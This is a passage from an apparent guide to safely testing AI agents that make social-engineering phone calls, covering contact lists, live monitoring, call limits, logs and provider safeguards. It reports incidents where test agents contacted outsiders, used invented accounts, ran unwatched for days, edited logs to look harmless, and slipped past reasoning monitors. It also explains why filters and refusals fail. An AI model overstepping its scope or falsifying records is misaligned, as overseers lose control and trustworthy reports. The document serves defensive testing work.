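| Fixed list of contacts, enforced outside the model | The agent wrote to people who had no part in the test | An employee transfers the call to someone who is not on the list |
| Person listening live, with a stop control | Nobody was watching the runs | The caller asks a forbidden question before the listener can react |
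| Limits on calls, messages and running time | The activity continued for days | The first call causes harm |
| Limits on stored data and access keys | Later agents reused what earlier ones had left behind | An answer has already reached another company's computers |
| Explicit prohibitions | The instructions did not rule out social engineering | The model ignores them |
| Logs that the agent can't change | The agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless | Nobody reads them |
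| Named person responsible | AISI did not review its decision on internet access in time | That person misjudges the risk |

#### Contacts

The contact list works only if the agent has no other way to reach people. The tester can store the numbers in the dialling program and let the agent choose an entry, such as "employee 47", without seeing or changing the number behind it. The program rejects requests to contact anyone else, whatever reason the agent gives. The agent should also be unable to open new accounts, since the agent at AISI used invented ones to support its story.

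ViKing's design already did much to keep it within the permitted scope, because the operator supplied each phone number and the model produced only text. An agent that also researches employees, chooses whom to call and sends messages during the call can leave that scope in many more ways. Testers can reduce the risk by collecting the public information beforehand and giving the agent a fixed copy.

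#### Monitoring

A person can approve an email before it is sent, but someone monitoring a live call can only interrupt it. The monitor's stop control should also cancel any calls still in the queue. *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance from the Australian government (November 2026), recommends testing emergency shutdown procedures. Before a calling test, the staff running it could have the software phone them so they can practise ending the call.

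Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a program for the company's internal tests that detects and blocks attempts to leave the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a monitor should compare the agent's actions with the permitted scope and not rely on the agent's explanation. Anthropic ran newer monitors that check models' reasoning on its own incidents, and they would have missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. For an automated caller, the monitor needs access to the number dialled and the words spoken.

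#### Instructions and limits

Anthropic asks outside testers to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims ("You do not have internet access"). In Anthropic's own incidents, the claim was false, which may have led the models to doubt that what they saw was real. For the same reason, a tester should not tell an automated caller that the employees it calls are simulated.

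Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that every task has a solution. A test on people can't guarantee one, because well-trained employees may all refuse. The agent's instructions should therefore treat "no answer" as a valid result, and the dialling program should limit how often the agent can call the same person.

A limit on the total number of calls matters most when nobody notices a fault. If ten lines ran unwatched for three days, each at ViKing's pace of 33 calls an hour, they would make almost 24,000 calls. A limit of 200 would stop them after about 36 minutes.

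#### Records and responsibility

Keeping detailed logs can conflict with the duty to store little data about employees. A tester can keep the time, number and outcome of each call, along with every action the software took, and delete the recordings and answers much sooner. The action log should outlast the test because an incident may be discovered months later. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed an incident from January 2026, which the company found only in August.

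The named person should also approve the test again whenever the model changes, because a setup that was safe with last year's model may give a newer one too much freedom. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people must take responsibility for what agents do. He also criticised the lack of supervision, saying, "You just don't test without monitoring."

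AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by October AISI had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests, and could resume most of them.

### What model providers can add

Companies that supply language models can refuse requests, filter inputs and outputs, and close accounts. These measures did little to stop the systems of 2024, whose builders used ordinary commercial services. Refusals are a weak barrier to social engineering because a model that refuses to ask which remote-access software a company uses would also refuse when a real IT contractor needed to know.

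The same difficulty applies to filters. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, one of its generally available models, would have blocked all three incidents it analysed in depth. But those were technical attacks, and the company describes the filters as blocking activities such as writing malware. The contractor's call contains no malware, so this result is weak evidence of whether a filter would stop it.

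Account checks screen the customer rather than the words used. They could help a provider distinguish a testing firm with a client's written permission from an anonymous caller, and they leave a record for investigators. They fail if a criminal takes over someone else's account. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) describes a politically motivated hacker who attacked several victims using stolen access keys. The company disrupted the activity and strengthened its safeguards, but a check at sign-up would have approved the keys' rightful owner.

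Since the incidents, Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. By default, the test runs in an isolated environment with no internet access, and testers check beforehand whether the model can escape from it. They state the scope in every prompt and run a live monitor that ends the exercise if the agent leaves that scope. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic works with the testers to work out whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that goes out of scope. OpenAI announced in August that it would review its own approach, including how it agrees on scope and handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards.

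These arrangements are for organisations that test models. Anthropic's practices do not apply to customers who use models with the normal safeguards, and neither company's announcement covers a security firm that wants to phone a client's employees under a false identity. The client's permission doesn't bind the provider, so the firm should get the provider's written confirmation that the use is allowed. The firm may need several confirmations for an automated caller, because different companies can supply the language model, the voice and the telephone line.

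Each supplier also sees only part of the test. The telephone company sees hundreds of short calls but may not know the pretext, while the model provider sees the pretext but may not know whom the software is calling. Either could mistake an attack for an authorised test, or stop an authorised test halfway because it looks like an attack. None of the suppliers' checks apply to a model that an attacker runs on their own machine.
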